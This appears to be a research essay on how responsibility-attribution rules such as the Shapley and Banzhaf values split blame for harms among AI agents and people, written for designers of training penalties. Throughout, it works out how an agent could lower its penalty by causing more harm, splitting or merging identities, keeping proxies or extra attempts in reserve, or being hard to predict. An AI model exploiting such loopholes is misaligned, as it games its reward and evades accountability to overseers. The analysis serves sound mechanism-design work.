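In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. As EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains her idea, the human in a highly automated system can end up absorbing most of the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails. This protects the technology and leaves the nearest operator with the blame, whether or not anyone intended it.

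Suppose the approver has a duty to check every plan, and a proper check takes five minutes. She can check 96 plans in an eight-hour shift. If the agent submits 300, she has to approve 204 unchecked or stop the plant's work. Suppose she approves them and one causes a spill. Her refusal would have prevented it, so her involvement is 1, and the record shows she approved the plan without checking it. She is therefore culpable. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which protects people who fulfil their duties but doesn't require that the duties be possible to fulfil.

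A broad duty also makes its holder a cause of many more harms. A person whose duty is to check everything, for example, becomes a cause of every harm that a check would have caught. Du and Chen ran a group of language models on school mathematics problems, with one component that had a duty to combine the others' answers by a declared method. In 138 of 145 failures, that component was a joint cause with a model that had made an error, because doing its duty would have prevented the failure.

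Du and Chen's framework can be used to judge a party by whether it followed its specification or, more leniently, by whether a reasonable agent would have acted as it did. A duty may also take account of how many plans the approver received, because her inputs are on the record. But the record may not show that she was tired or that the display was confusing. If the agent kept to its own duties, the more lenient standard may also leave no party culpable for the spill.

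Du and Chen also draw the corollary from Theorem 1 that a party whose policy would satisfy its duty on every possible input can be sure in advance that it will never be culpable, whatever the others do. The approver has no such policy, since the agent can always send more plans than she can check. A designer could give her one by requiring her only to check as many plans as time allows, and letting unchecked plans expire without running. An agent that submitted 300 plans would then lose the task reward from the 204 she did not check, and none of those plans could cause a spill.

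### Are honest parties safer in security protocols?

Computer scientists have worked on a similar problem in security protocols, which are fixed rules for exchanging messages. *Accountability* (Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010) proposed a general definition of accountability for tasks such as voting and contract signing, which rely on authorities that might misbehave. Some protocols have a property called non-frameability, meaning nobody can make an honest party look guilty.

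*Accountable Liveness* (2025) describes a version for networks of computers that must agree on a shared log. If two honest computers have inconsistent logs, their records can be used to produce a certificate of guilt. The certificate identifies a fairly large set of guilty computers and never includes an honest one.

Du and Chen point out that non-frameability protects people from false accusations, but the accusation in their case is true because the harm did depend on the innocent person. They ask whether she broke a rule, much as a protocol designer would. But they can't offer the second half of the guarantee, that enough guilty parties will be found. In the networks that *Accountable Liveness* describes, inconsistent logs are proof that a substantial fraction of the computers broke the protocol, whereas everyone at a plant can follow the rules and still cause a spill.

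### Responsibility for leaving nobody responsible

Jiang and Naumov deal differently with harms that seem to have no responsible party. They count a party as responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the harm would not occur, whatever the parties after it did. Suppose both factories now have 20 kg of pollutant, A decides first, and both dump it. A could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, because B might have dumped its pollutant anyway. By the time B decided, it was too late to save them. Neither factory is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call a responsibility gap.

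But A could have prevented the gap by holding back, because B would then have been responsible for any harm. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A second-order responsible: it is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the dead fish. With more factories, there can be gaps at the second order too, which lead to a third order, and so on. They proved that if n parties each act once, in turn, and the harm was avoidable at the start, somebody is always responsible at order n or lower. Working out whether a particular order is enough is hard. Even for the first order, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP, and it gets harder with each further order.

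*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) suggests that in an organisation, a first-order gap often shows that managers failed to assign tasks in a way that made someone accountable, while a second-order gap often comes from leaders' failure to define the managers' roles. This sounds like a good way to trace an impossible duty back to whoever imposed it.

However, a human approver at the end of the process prevents the gap. Suppose two AI agents can each propose the plan that causes the spill, one proposal is enough, and a person has to approve it. Both agents propose it and she approves. The first agent could not have guaranteed safety, because the second might have proposed the plan anyway, and neither could the second, because the first had already proposed it. Only the approver could have guaranteed safety, by refusing. She is therefore the only responsible party under Jiang and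 Naumov's definition, no matter how many plans she had to check that day. Since there is no gap, nobody is responsible at a higher order.

Du and Chen's certificate gives a different result if the agents' reference policies are to propose nothing unsafe. Undoing one agent's proposal leaves the approver decisive because the other proposal remains, but undoing both means there is no spill for her to be involved in. The certificate therefore lists both agents and gives each a grade of 1/2 for making her decisive.

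## Can an agent lower its share by behaving worse?

The plant again has one supervisor and one AI agent, each with a single identity. The supervisor has left the valve open, and the agent can finish its task in two ways. Running the pump spills 60 units, but only because the valve is open. Draining the tank through a side pipe spills 40 units whether the valve is open or not. The agent's default is to do neither.

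If the agent runs the pump, 60 units spill, and the Shapley value assigns it 30 because the spill needed both the pump and the open valve. If it drains the tank instead, 40 units spill, and the Shapley value assigns it all 40 because the open valve then adds nothing to the spill. Each division is easy to defend on its own, but an agent that compares them will run the pump, which spills 20 more units and lowers its penalty by 10.

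A rule has performance monotonicity if it never creates this incentive. With everyone else's policies fixed, an agent must not get more blame for switching to a policy that gives an equal or better joint result. The difference score meets this condition in the example, since it assigns 60 units of blame for the pump and 40 for the side pipe.

### A better action that brings more blame

Triantafyllou and colleagues (2021) introduced performance monotonicity and showed that the Shapley value lacks it. They study teams that share one reward. A team's inefficiency is the expected reward of its best joint policy minus that of the policies it actually followed. For any group of agents in the team, they also calculate how much the expected reward would rise if those agents switched to their best policies and the others kept their actual policies. An agent joins a group by improving its conduct,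 so the calculation counts harm removed instead of harm added, but the Shapley value is the same either way.

In their counterexample, agents A and B each pick 0, 1 or 2. If either picks 1, the team gets 0.9. Otherwise it gets 2 if at least one of them picks 2, and nothing if both pick 0. B picks 0. If A also picks 0, the team loses the full 2 units it could have had. If A picks 1, the loss is only 1.1. The table shows how much A's improvement would add in each order:

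| | A picked 0 | A picked 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A improves first | 2 | 1.1 |
| A improves after B | 0 | 1.1 |
| A's Shapley value | 1 | 1.1 |

The first row falls, as it should, by the 0.9 that A's better choice gained for the team. The second row causes the failure because it rises by 1.1. When A picked 0, B could have rescued the whole outcome by picking 2, which leaves nothing for A to add afterwards. When A picked 1, B could not have helped, so the whole remaining loss falls on A. Because the second row rises by more than the first falls, A's blame goes up by 0.1, even though A's choice cut the loss almost in half.

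The same two cases exclude many other rules. When both agents pick 0, they are interchangeable, so symmetry and full distribution require a share of 1 unit each. When A picks 1, B adds nothing to any group's loss. A rule that assigns a zero share to such a party and distributes the whole loss must assign 1.1 to A. No rule can therefore combine performance monotonicity with full distribution, symmetry and a zero share for parties that add nothing. The theorem is stated for losses, so a designer can apply it to a penalty without reversing it.

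Whether A gains by picking 0 depends on what else is in its reward. If A also received the team's reward, picking 0 would lower that reward by 0.9 and A's penalty by 0.1β, so A would gain only if the penalty's weight β were above 9. If A's own task reward is the same either way, it gains at any positive β.

### Leaving part of the loss unassigned

The raw Banzhaf value doesn't require full distribution, but it still fails the same example because it equals the Shapley value when there are two agents. It can also assign a team more total blame than the team's loss, as it did in Triantafyllou and colleagues' test with four agents who all failed to act.

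The agents in that test have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the team does well only if the combined weight of those who act reaches a threshold. The table gives the total blame, calculated from those weights, as a multiple of the loss. Its last column is for average participation, a rule that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose.

| Threshold | Fewest agents needed | Difference score | Raw Banzhaf value | Shapley value | Average participation |
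|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.07 |

With a threshold of 7, the agents with weights 3 and 4 can succeed together, and each is decisive in that pair, so the raw Banzhaf value counts the pair twice. Across all the groups that succeed, there are ten decisive memberships, each worth one eighth of the loss, so the shares add up to ten eighths of the loss. If the agents had equal weights and any two were enough, there would be twelve decisive memberships. The Shapley value avoids this overcounting because exactly one agent is decisive in each order of joining.

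For each possible group of agents, average participation splits the loss that the group could have avoided into equal portions, one for each member who makes a difference to at least one group. An agent's blame is the sum of its portions divided by the number of groups. The agents' total blame is therefore the average loss that a group could have avoided, which can't be more than the whole loss.

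The game with A and B has three groups: A alone, B alone, and both. If both agents picked 0, A's portions are 2 for the group containing only itself and 1 for the pair, so its blame is 3/3 = 1. If A picked 1, its portion is 1.1 for each of those groups, because B no longer counts, so its blame is 2.2/3, or about 0.73. Better conduct now brings A less blame, but about 0.37 of the loss goes unassigned when A picks 1.

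However, the repair is only partial. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that it works for changes of policy that leave the same agents making a difference, but in this game B stops making one. The rule happens to give the right answer here, but a small change to the rewards makes it give the wrong one. Suppose picking 1 earns the team 0.4 instead of 0.9. By picking 1, A then reduces the loss from 2 to 1.6, but its blame under average participation rises from 1 to 3.2/3, or about 1.07.

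Unassigned loss is also a problem because, as Triantafyllou and colleagues note, agents who receive too little blame have less reason to behave well. In the last row of the table, all four agents together bear a fifteenth of the loss. A designer could raise β by a factor of 15 to compensate, but the agents in the first row would then bear 15 times what the team lost.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested the rules in a grid world where two agents control one vehicle-like actor. The first chooses where to move, sometimes following a policy that underestimates certain penalties. The second can overrule it at a penalty of 0.05, and plans its interventions using an estimate of how often the first will choose well, which was actually 40% of the time. The team does best when this estimate is correct, so a rule that encourages good performance should assign the second agent the least blame at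 that point. The difference score and average participation did so. The Shapley and raw Banzhaf values were lowest at a wrong estimate, so the second agent could have reduced its blame by misjudging its partner. The experiment doesn't show an agent acting on this incentive, because the second agent was maximising the team's reward, not minimising its blame.

### Being ready to do it again

An agent can also lower its degree of responsibility through actions it never takes. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) examines responsibility for single events, such as one lost game or one death, rather than for average performance.

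In one of their examples, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water. He poisons it at the first, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Under a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure adapted to sequences of actions, his degree of responsibility is the number of his actions in the cause divided by the number of changes needed to save the victim. If he had planned to try only once, changing that one action would have saved the victim, so his degree is 1. If he would have used the second chance after finding the water clean, saving the victim requires changing both the poisoning that happened and the one that would have replaced it. Only the first poisoning counts as a cause, so his degree falls to 1/2.

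The more determined assassin is therefore less responsible for the same death. If he had nine more attempts in reserve, his degree of responsibility would be 1/10. Adding interchangeable pumps dilutes responsibility in the same way, but an agent with attempts in reserve needs neither a second identity nor a second harmful act.

Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this for an agent acting alone by not counting changes to what the agent itself would have done. The assassin then has degree 1 whatever he planned for the second chance. But the formula still counts changes to what other agents would have done, so an agent can still lower its degree by having a proxy ready to act. If an accomplice stood ready to poison the water instead, two changes would be needed, only one of them the assassin's, and his degree would be 1/2 again.

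They also changed the definition of a cause, which matters when one agent reacts to another. For example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and an assassin watches, then poisons the other drink. If the bodyguard chooses the water, that choice is a cause of the death under Halpern and Pearl's definition, because the victim would have lived if the bodyguard had chosen the wine and the assassin had still poisoned it. But the assassin would have switched drinks, so the bodyguard had no control over whether the victim died.

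The new definition starts from a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have averted the outcome. An action in this set is a cause if the agent would have had the same information in the altered world, and only a condition if the information would have been different. Under this definition, the assassin's poisoning is the only cause of the death, and the bodyguard has no responsibility for it.

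To see how much the definitions matter, they used a team version of the card game Goofspiel. In each round, four players in two teams each bid a card for a prize, and the team with the higher total wins it. They took 250 games of four to eight rounds that one team had failed to win, and searched for sets of up to four changed bids that would have given that team the win. Even a five-round game that ended 0–0 had 19 combinations of causes and conditions. Which of the two teammates bore more responsibility depended on how the measure weighted these combinations.

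The team made 12 bids in each six-round game. In at least half of those games, Halpern and Pearl's definition counted as parts of causes two or more bids that the new definition would have treated as conditions. The largest total change in the two players' degrees of responsibility from correcting such errors was between 50% and 112%, depending on the measure. Those figures are for the most affected games, so they show how wrong a penalty could be at worst but are little guide to a typical one. The players also followed fixed rules and had nothing to gain from a lower degree of responsibility.

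### Trading blame against reward

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) do give agents a reason to lower their share. Each agent maximises its expected reward minus λ times its degree of responsibility, where λ plays the same role as β. The degree is a Shapley value calculated from probabilities. For each group of agents, they keep the members' strategies fixed, assume everyone else acts to make the harm as unlikely as possible, and record the remaining probability of harm. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

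In their running example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow. If the first car brakes, it fails to stop 20% of the time, and the second fails 60% of the time. They crash unless at least one stops. Their definition gives:

| Who brakes | Chance of a crash | First car's degree | Second car's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 20% | 0 | 0.08 |
| Second only | 60% | 0.48 | 0 |
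| Neither | 100% | 0.64 | 0.24 |

When neither car brakes, the first bears more of the blame because its brakes work better. The two cars' degrees of blame add up to 0.88, since the remaining 12% was unavoidable.

Suppose braking is worth 3 to the first car and 1 to the second, not braking is worth 2 and 3, and a crash subtracts 3 and 1 from their payoffs. With λ = 10, the first car always does better by braking. The second car's expected payoff is then 3 − 0.2 − 0.8 = 2 if it doesn't brake and 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 if it does, so it doesn't brake. It would brake only if λ were above 24. Mu and Najib use the same payoffs but report a different equilibrium, in which the cars brake with probabilities 0.42 and 0.625. The formulas behind that result give both cars a degree of 0 when neither brakes, which contradicts Mu and Najib's earlier figures of 0.64 and 0.24.

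Neither car gains by behaving worse in this game, but the definition allows it. Take the choices of A and B again, and let the harm be certain if both pick 0, have a 55% chance if either picks 1, and otherwise never happen. Picking 0 or 1 earns an agent 6 units, picking 2 earns nothing, and λ is 10. The table shows what A ends up with:

| | B picks 0 | B picks 1 | B picks 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picks 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
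| A picks 1 | 0.5 | 3.25 | 0.5 |
| A picks 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B each do best by picking 0, whatever the other does. In the only equilibrium, both pick 0, the harm is certain, and each agent ends up with 1 unit. If both picked 1, each would end up with 3.25 units and the harm would happen 55% of the time. The difference score would remove the equilibrium at 0 if each agent's default were its best available action. With B picking 0, A's penalty would be 10 units for picking 0 and 5.5 for picking 1, so A would pick 1.

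### Other agents' goals and policies

The 2021 and 2022 papers are about teams, but their counterexamples use only the joint loss and what each agent could have done about it, so the impossibility theorem applies equally to rivals. A guarantee of performance monotonicity is harder to extend to rivals because it assumes the other agents' policies stay fixed, and rivals may respond to one agent's better conduct by behaving worse.

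Mu and Najib model agents as selfish but calculate their degrees as if everyone outside a group would cooperate to prevent the harm. In the last game, A's degree is only 0.5 when both pick 0, because B could have picked 2, even though B was never going to.

All these methods also require knowing what agents would have done in situations that never arose, such as the assassin's second attempt, which exists only in his policy. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, studied cases where the chance events behind an outcome are also unknown. They sampled possible values for those events, calculated the degrees of responsibility for each sample and averaged the results. In some of their card games, the record contained so little information about the chance events that even unlimited computing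 power might not have produced a good approximation.

When only estimates of the policies are available, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest assigning each agent the least blame consistent with those estimates, so that no agent is blamed too much because the designer lacks information. In their tests, the cautious version of the difference score assigned no blame even when the estimates were only slightly uncertain. The principle protects people whose conduct is hard to reconstruct, but it would also reward an AI agent for being hard to predict, since a wider range of possible policies can lower that minimum but never raise it.

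## Can any division rule resist both splitting and merging?

Under the Shapley value, an agent that runs two pumps has a reason to register them separately if either one is enough to cause the spill, and as one if the spill requires both. Most of the other rules a designer could choose have the same fault, and two small games are enough to prove it.

### What two small games rule out

Yokoo and colleagues proved that no rule for dividing a gain can treat interchangeable parties alike, distribute the whole gain and make false names unprofitable. Their proof uses the earlier example of a project that needs three skills, two of which belong to the same agent. Any rule with the first two properties, not only the Shapley value, gives that agent 1/2 of the gain if it uses one name and 1/3 for each name if it uses two. Splitting therefore raises its total from 1/2 to 2/3.

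When the parties divide a harm, no rule that meets the same two requirements can resist merging. This follows from the same two games with one more step, though Yokoo and colleagues don't draw the conclusion. If the spill needs the open valve and both pumps, the requirements set the agent's share at 40 units under two names and 30 under one, so the agent gains by merging.

A division rule can satisfy symmetry and full distribution and still resist splitting. Equal division does so by assigning everyone on the list the same amount of blame. If an agent with k identities shares a total blame of 60 with one supervisor, the agent's share is 60k/(k + 1), which rises with every extra identity. But equal division also assigns a bystander on the list as much blame as the supervisor.

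If we also require that a party pays nothing when it adds no harm to any group, no rule can always deter splitting, even if we drop symmetry. Suppose a warehouse floor collapses once it holds 2 tonnes, and three loads of 1 tonne stand on it. If one operator owns two of the loads and registers them as one, that combined load causes the collapse by itself. The third load adds no harm, so the operator pays all 60 units. To keep the operator from paying less by splitting, the two loads' separate shares must total at least 60, which leaves at most 0 for the third. The same reasoning applies whichever two loads the operator owns, so all three shares must be 0 or less. This is impossible because they must add up to 60.

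Van den Brink (2012) proved a closely related theorem in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*. No rule can distribute the whole amount, give nothing to parties that add nothing, and also be collusion neutral, meaning that two parties' combined share stays the same when they act as one.

Van den Brink also found an exception. Some rules satisfy all three requirements if parties can act together only when a communication network connects them, and that network has no loops. Park and Ju (2016) showed that such a rule exists exactly when the network is a tree, meaning that it is connected and has no loops. But such a rule can treat equal loads differently. If the three loads, which weigh the same, stand in a row and only neighbours can merge, the argument above still shows that the two end loads must be assigned nothing. It no longer applies to the middle load,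 because the end loads can't merge with each other, so the middle load is assigned all 60 units.

Another option is to fix the shares in advance. In a 2009 version of this work, van den Brink proved that a rule has full distribution, collusion neutrality and linearity (a slightly stronger form of additivity) only if it divides every harm by the same fixed weights. Tonnage is a natural choice of weight. An operator with 2 of the 6 tonnes on a floor is then assigned a third of the damage, however it registers its goods. But fixed weights don't depend on what anybody did. If the agent's weight is one half, it is assigned half of every spill, including spills it had nothing to do with, so it again has a reason to interfere with other people, like the robot that pushed the sushi away.

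### Harms that grow faster as more parties join

Perhaps a rule could resist both manipulations if designers used it only for certain harms. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and Splitting in Cooperative Games*, studied convex games, in which a party adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. The spill that needs both pumps is convex, but the spill that needs only one isn't, because the second pump adds 60 units when it joins the supervisor alone and nothing when the first pump is already running.

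They proved that, even for convex games, no rule that ignores names can resist both splitting and merging. Their proof also covers cases in which every party would do some damage alone. Suppose machines A and B would each do 1 unit of harm alone and C would do 2. A and B together would do 4 units, either of them with C would do 3, and all three would do 6. Assume that merging and splitting never change anyone's total blame.

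1. If A and B merge, there is one party that does 4 units alone and one that does 2, and together they do 6. We get the same two-party game by merging two of three identical machines that do 2 units each. Each of those machines pays 2, so the merged party pays 4. A and B must therefore pay 2 each, which leaves 2 for C.
2. If B and C merge instead, there is one party that does 3 units alone and one that does 1, and together they do 6. We get this game by merging three of four identical machines that do 1, 2, 3 or 6 units when one, two, three or four of them run. Each of those pays 1.5, so the merged party pays 4.5. But B and C paid only 4 when they were separate.

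A division rule can resist one of the two manipulations. The Dutta–Ray solution picks the most equal division in which every group is assigned at least the harm it would have done without the others. Knudsen and Østerdal proved that, when parties divide a convex gain under this rule, merging never increases their combined share. For a convex harm, the same inequality means that splitting never reduces the share assigned. The Shapley value has no such guarantee. In one of Knudsen and Østerdal's examples, four identical parties produce 1, 3, 6 or 9 units depending on how many take part. Two of them have a combined Shapley value of 4.5 if they are separate and about 4.67 if they merge. If those units were harm, a controller could therefore slightly reduce its share by splitting.

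The guarantee doesn't cover the two interchangeable pumps, where the agent gains most from splitting. The supervisor and the first pump would have spilled 60 units without the second, so together they must be blamed for at least 60, which leaves no blame for the second pump. By the same argument, the first pump gets no blame either. Under any symmetric rule that meets these minimums, the agent can therefore cut its share of the blame from 30 units to zero by splitting.

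Knudsen and Østerdal also describe a simple rule meant to resist the opposite manipulation. It assigns everything to whoever would have produced the most alone. For harms, merging should therefore never lower a party's share, since a merged party does at least as much harm alone as its members did. This works if somebody would have done some harm alone. In the spill that needs all three contributions, nobody would have, so the parties tie and receive equal shares, and merging reduces the agent's share by 10 units as before. Yokoo and colleagues' theorem implies that no change to the tie-breaking could fix this without giving up symmetry.

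### Collusion under the Banzhaf value

The raw Banzhaf value escapes these theorems by giving up full distribution. If two parties merge, their total stays the same. To see why, take any group S of the other parties and compare what two parties, i and j, add to it. Half of the groups that i can join contain j and half don't, so i's average for this S is

½[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] + ½[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})].

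Swapping i and j gives the average for j. When we add the two averages, everything cancels except v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S), which is what the merged party adds to S.

Lehrer's *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988) used a property of this kind to single out the Banzhaf value. Casajus's *Collusion, quarrel, and the Banzhaf value* (2014) showed that, with a fixed list of parties, only the Banzhaf value satisfies both a collusion property and the requirement that a party that adds the same amount to every group receives exactly that amount. A designer who wants both must therefore use the Banzhaf value and accept that the shares may add up to more or less than the harm. The neutrality also covers only two parties at a time, so three jointly necessary pumps are still assigned less of the harm in total than a single pump would be.

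Parties can also collude without merging. *Collusion Properties of Values* (Haller, 1994) compares two kinds of agreement. Under a proxy agreement, one party acts for both, which has much the same effect as a merger. Under an association agreement, both parties are still counted separately, but whenever either joins a group, it contributes as if both had joined. Haller showed that a proxy agreement lowers two players' combined Shapley value in some weighted voting games, and that an association agreement lowers it when everybody has one vote and the quorum is high enough. The two players lose voting power in these games, but if the same rule divided blame for a harm, they would take less of the blame.

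In the spill that needs both pumps, suppose the agent wires them together so that starting either one starts both. The supervisor and either pump are then enough to cause the spill. Under the Shapley value, the agent's total falls from 40 units to 20, which is less than the 30 it would be assigned after a merger. The list still has three names, and 60 units still spill. Under the raw Banzhaf value, the agent's total is 30 both before and after the wiring.

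### What the Shapley value is immune to

This example seems to conflict with a theorem in the Shapley value's favour. In *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, Basteck and Huettner (2023) proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that is symmetric, distributes the full amount, gives a zero share to parties that add nothing, and is immune to two kinds of manipulation by groups. The theorem applies to any fixed list of parties, except a list of exactly two.

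The first kind of immunity is to reallocation inside a group. The group's members may change how much each of them, or each smaller group of them, produces, as long as they don't change what the whole group produces or anything that outsiders add to it. Under the Shapley value, the group's total share then stays the same, whether the parties are dividing a gain or a harm. Suppose the two pumps also wreck 20 units of equipment, with or without the valve. Whether the agent arranges for the first pump to do the damage, or the second, or for the damage to need both, its share of the blame for the equipment is 20 units.

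The other kind of immunity guarantees that a group's total never rises when the group itself produces less and nothing else changes. For harms, this means a group can't lower its total blame by doing more damage on its own. A designer would want that, so this guarantee also remains useful when the rule divides harms instead of gains.

Wiring the pumps together falls outside both guarantees because it changes what the supervisor adds. Without the wiring, her open valve adds nothing when only one pump runs, and with it the valve adds 60. Suppose again that the pumps spill a and b when running alone with the valve open, and c when running together. The agent's total for two separate pumps simplifies to

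(4c − a − b)/6.

The agent's bill depends on the actual spill, c, and on a and b, two spills that didn't happen. Each unit the agent adds to a or b lowers its bill by a sixth of a unit. If the agent makes only the first pump able to cause the spill without the other, that pump's share and the supervisor's each rise from 20 to 30, and the second pump's falls from 20 to zero.

Basteck and Huettner point out this limit themselves, using the example of a company that divides credit for new customers among search, display and email advertising. The managers of search and email reattribute 12 units of their joint success to email alone. If this doesn't change anything that display adds, the combined Shapley value of search and email stays the same. If it reduces what display adds to email, their combined value rises by 2. Basteck and Huettner also proved that, with three or more parties, equal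 division is the only symmetric rule with full distribution that meets a stronger requirement, which would rule out this manipulation. So the theorem is a good reason to prefer the Shapley value when the group can't control outsiders' contributions, but that condition doesn't hold for an agent that can redesign its own pumps.

### Dividing by input instead of by name

Yokoo and colleagues suggest making names irrelevant by having the designer calculate a share for every skill. For harms, the designer would calculate a share for every input, such as the open valve and each running pump, and each party would bear the shares for the inputs it supplied. Whether it uses one name or two, an agent with two pumps would bear 20 units if the pumps are interchangeable and 40 if both are necessary.

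They also found that this method rewards an agent for hiding skills. An agent with two interchangeable skills receives 1/3 of the gain if it declares both and 1/2 if it hides one. When the method divides a harm, the agent benefits from adding an input instead. An agent with one pump is assigned 30 units, and it can reduce this to 20 by running a second pump that isn't needed to cause the spill. A pump costs more than a name, so this is some improvement, but the agent now has a reason to waste electricity and to make the plant harder to shut down.

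Adding a redundant input can also raise the agent's share of the blame. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which a party adds less to larger groups than to smaller ones. In these games, copying a resource can increase its owner's total Shapley value. Suppose the agent's pump or a worker's tap would each be enough to flood a room, causing 60 units of harm. Each party's share is 30 units. If the agent runs a second pump, the harm is divided equally among three interchangeable inputs, and the agent's share rises to 40. In the spill, an extra pump lowers the agent's share because that harm also needs something from the supervisor.

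Somebody also has to decide what counts as one input. A pump won't run without its motor and its impeller, so the rule charges the agent 40 units for a single pump if the list of inputs includes both parts, but 30 if it includes only the pump. Yokoo and colleagues assume that the designer knows every possible skill in advance. In a plant, the list of inputs would need as much protection from the agent as the list of names.

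### Rules built for anonymous parties

To stop agents from hiding skills, Yokoo and colleagues designed the anonymity-proof core. It divides a gain by skill, gives every set of skills at least what that set could earn alone, and guarantees that an agent never receives more by declaring fewer skills. When the rule divides harms instead, it still resists splitting and merging, because payments still don't depend on names. The guarantee about hiding now means that running an extra pump never lowers the agent's bill, as the designer wants, but also that concealing a pump never raises the bill and may lower it.

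In the spill example with two interchangeable pumps, the rule's minimum payments assign 60 units of the penalty to the supervisor and none to the agent. Adding the second pump must not lower the agent's penalty, so that penalty must also be zero with one pump, even though the spill then depends on that pump. The agent therefore gains nothing by adding a pump, because it has no penalty to reduce.

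Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, proposed a less extreme rule. The designer first calculates Shapley values for all the inputs that could possibly be present, then divides any actual harm among the inputs that are present, in proportion to those values. Suppose the possible inputs are the valve and two interchangeable pumps. Their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of the harm. If only one pump runs, the agent pays

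60 × (1/6) / (2/3 + 1/6) = 12 units,

and if both run, it pays 20. Adding a pump now raises its bill, as it should.

The agent's share of the blame still depends on pumps that aren't running. If the plant had only one pump, the agent's share for the same spill would be 30 units, so an idle second pump on the designer's list reduces it by 18. With nine possible pumps and one running, the share is about 0.7 units. Ohta and colleagues compared their rule with the ordinary Shapley value in random games with 3 to 12 skills. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was about 0.1. In the spill with one of nine pumps running, it is 0.49, so the random games are a poor guide to harms with a lot of redundancy.

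The rule can also assign blame to an input that did nothing. Suppose a room floods if taps A and B are both open, or if C and D are. Today A, B and D are open. D contributes nothing because C is closed, but all four taps are equally important in the full list, so the three open taps split the 60 units equally and D's owner is assigned 20.

Ohta and colleagues proved that no rule with their guarantee can avoid this while distributing all the blame. If inputs that add nothing must receive no blame, A and B receive all 60 units today. One person might own both and could also open C. This mustn't lower that person's total blame, so A, B and C must together receive at least 60 units when all four taps are open. By the same argument, every set of three taps must receive at least 60. There are four such sets and each tap belongs to three, so the four taps together must receive at least 4 × 60/3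 = 80 units of blame for a flood of 60.

### Charging for everything a controller changed

The remaining option is to stop dividing the blame and give each controller a single difference score for all its identities together, based on how much harm would have occurred if all those identities had followed their defaults. The table compares this rule with the others for the spill in which either pump is enough, with the valve and two pumps as the possible inputs.

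| Rule | Agent pays, one pump | Agent pays, two pumps | Supervisor pays, two pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value by input | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Anonymity-proof core | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Anonymity-proof Shapley value | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| Controller's whole effect | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The agent's penalty is 60 units no matter how many pumps it uses or how many names it uses them under. More generally, the harm that would have occurred without the agent doesn't depend on what the agent did, as long as the agent doesn't influence anyone else. Two courses of action that cause the same harm therefore carry the same penalty, and each additional unit of harm the agent does raises its penalty by one unit. No other rule in the table gives the agent this incentive.

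The method works only if the designer knows which identities belong to which controller, a separate problem. It also fails if an outsider would have caused the same harm. If an unrelated firm's pump would have caused the spill by itself, the agent's charge drops from 60 to zero, and the firm's charge is also zero. An agent that could persuade the firm to run its pump would escape the whole penalty, unless the designer counted the firm's response among the agent's effects.

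### Does a penalty have to add up?

Under this method, the supervisor's and the agent's penalties add up to 120 units for a spill of 60. Economists would usually reject such a rule, because business partners can't pay out more than they earned and a group that shares a bill has to cover it. A penalty in training moves no money, so neither reason applies. A designer who still insists on full distribution is bound by all the impossibility theorems above, for the sake of a property that the penalty may not need.

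Full distribution also weakens deterrence. Suppose the valve is open, and running the pump would give the agent 40 units of task reward but cause 60 units of harm. The agent would leave the pump off if it were penalized for all 60 units, but it would run the pump if its share of the spill were only 30.

A larger penalty can also stop the agent from doing something worthwhile. Suppose running the pump is worth another 40 units to the supervisor's department, but the agent's reward doesn't include them. The total benefit is then 80 units, more than the 60 units of harm, but a penalty of 60 still stops the agent. A penalty of 30 would let it go ahead, because the agent would bear half the harm and receive half the benefit. But those proportions match only by luck, so adding the missing benefit to the agent's reward would be more reliable.

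A better argument for full distribution comes from cases where several parties could each have caused the harm alone. If two unrelated firms each run a pump that is enough to flood a room, each firm's whole effect is zero because the other pump would have flooded the room anyway. A rule that penalizes whole effects would then penalize neither firm, while full distribution ensures that someone is penalized. Full distribution also makes the numbers easier to interpret. Under a rule that assigns more than the whole harm, a manager who sees 60 units beside each of two names may wrongly conclude that 120 units spilled. Rules that assign less than the whole harm, such as average participation, avoid that mistake but let part of the harm go unpenalized.

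### Sharing a cost when anyone can invent names

Full distribution is harder to give up when the parties must cover an actual cost. *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (Mazorra, 2024) studies people who jointly pay for something that only contributors can use, such as a subscriber platform, and who may invent extra identities. Each person states how much access is worth to them. Under the Shapley mechanism, access goes to the largest group whose members are all willing to pay an equal share of the cost.

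A participant can gain by using false names here. Suppose the platform costs 1, and access is worth 0.9 to one person and 0.3 to each of two others. Split equally among three, the cost is about 0.33 each, which is too much for the last two, and no smaller group can cover it, so nobody gets access. If the first person adds a false identity, the cost per name falls to 0.25 and everybody accepts. The first person pays 0.5 for access worth 0.9, and the other two each gain 0.05.

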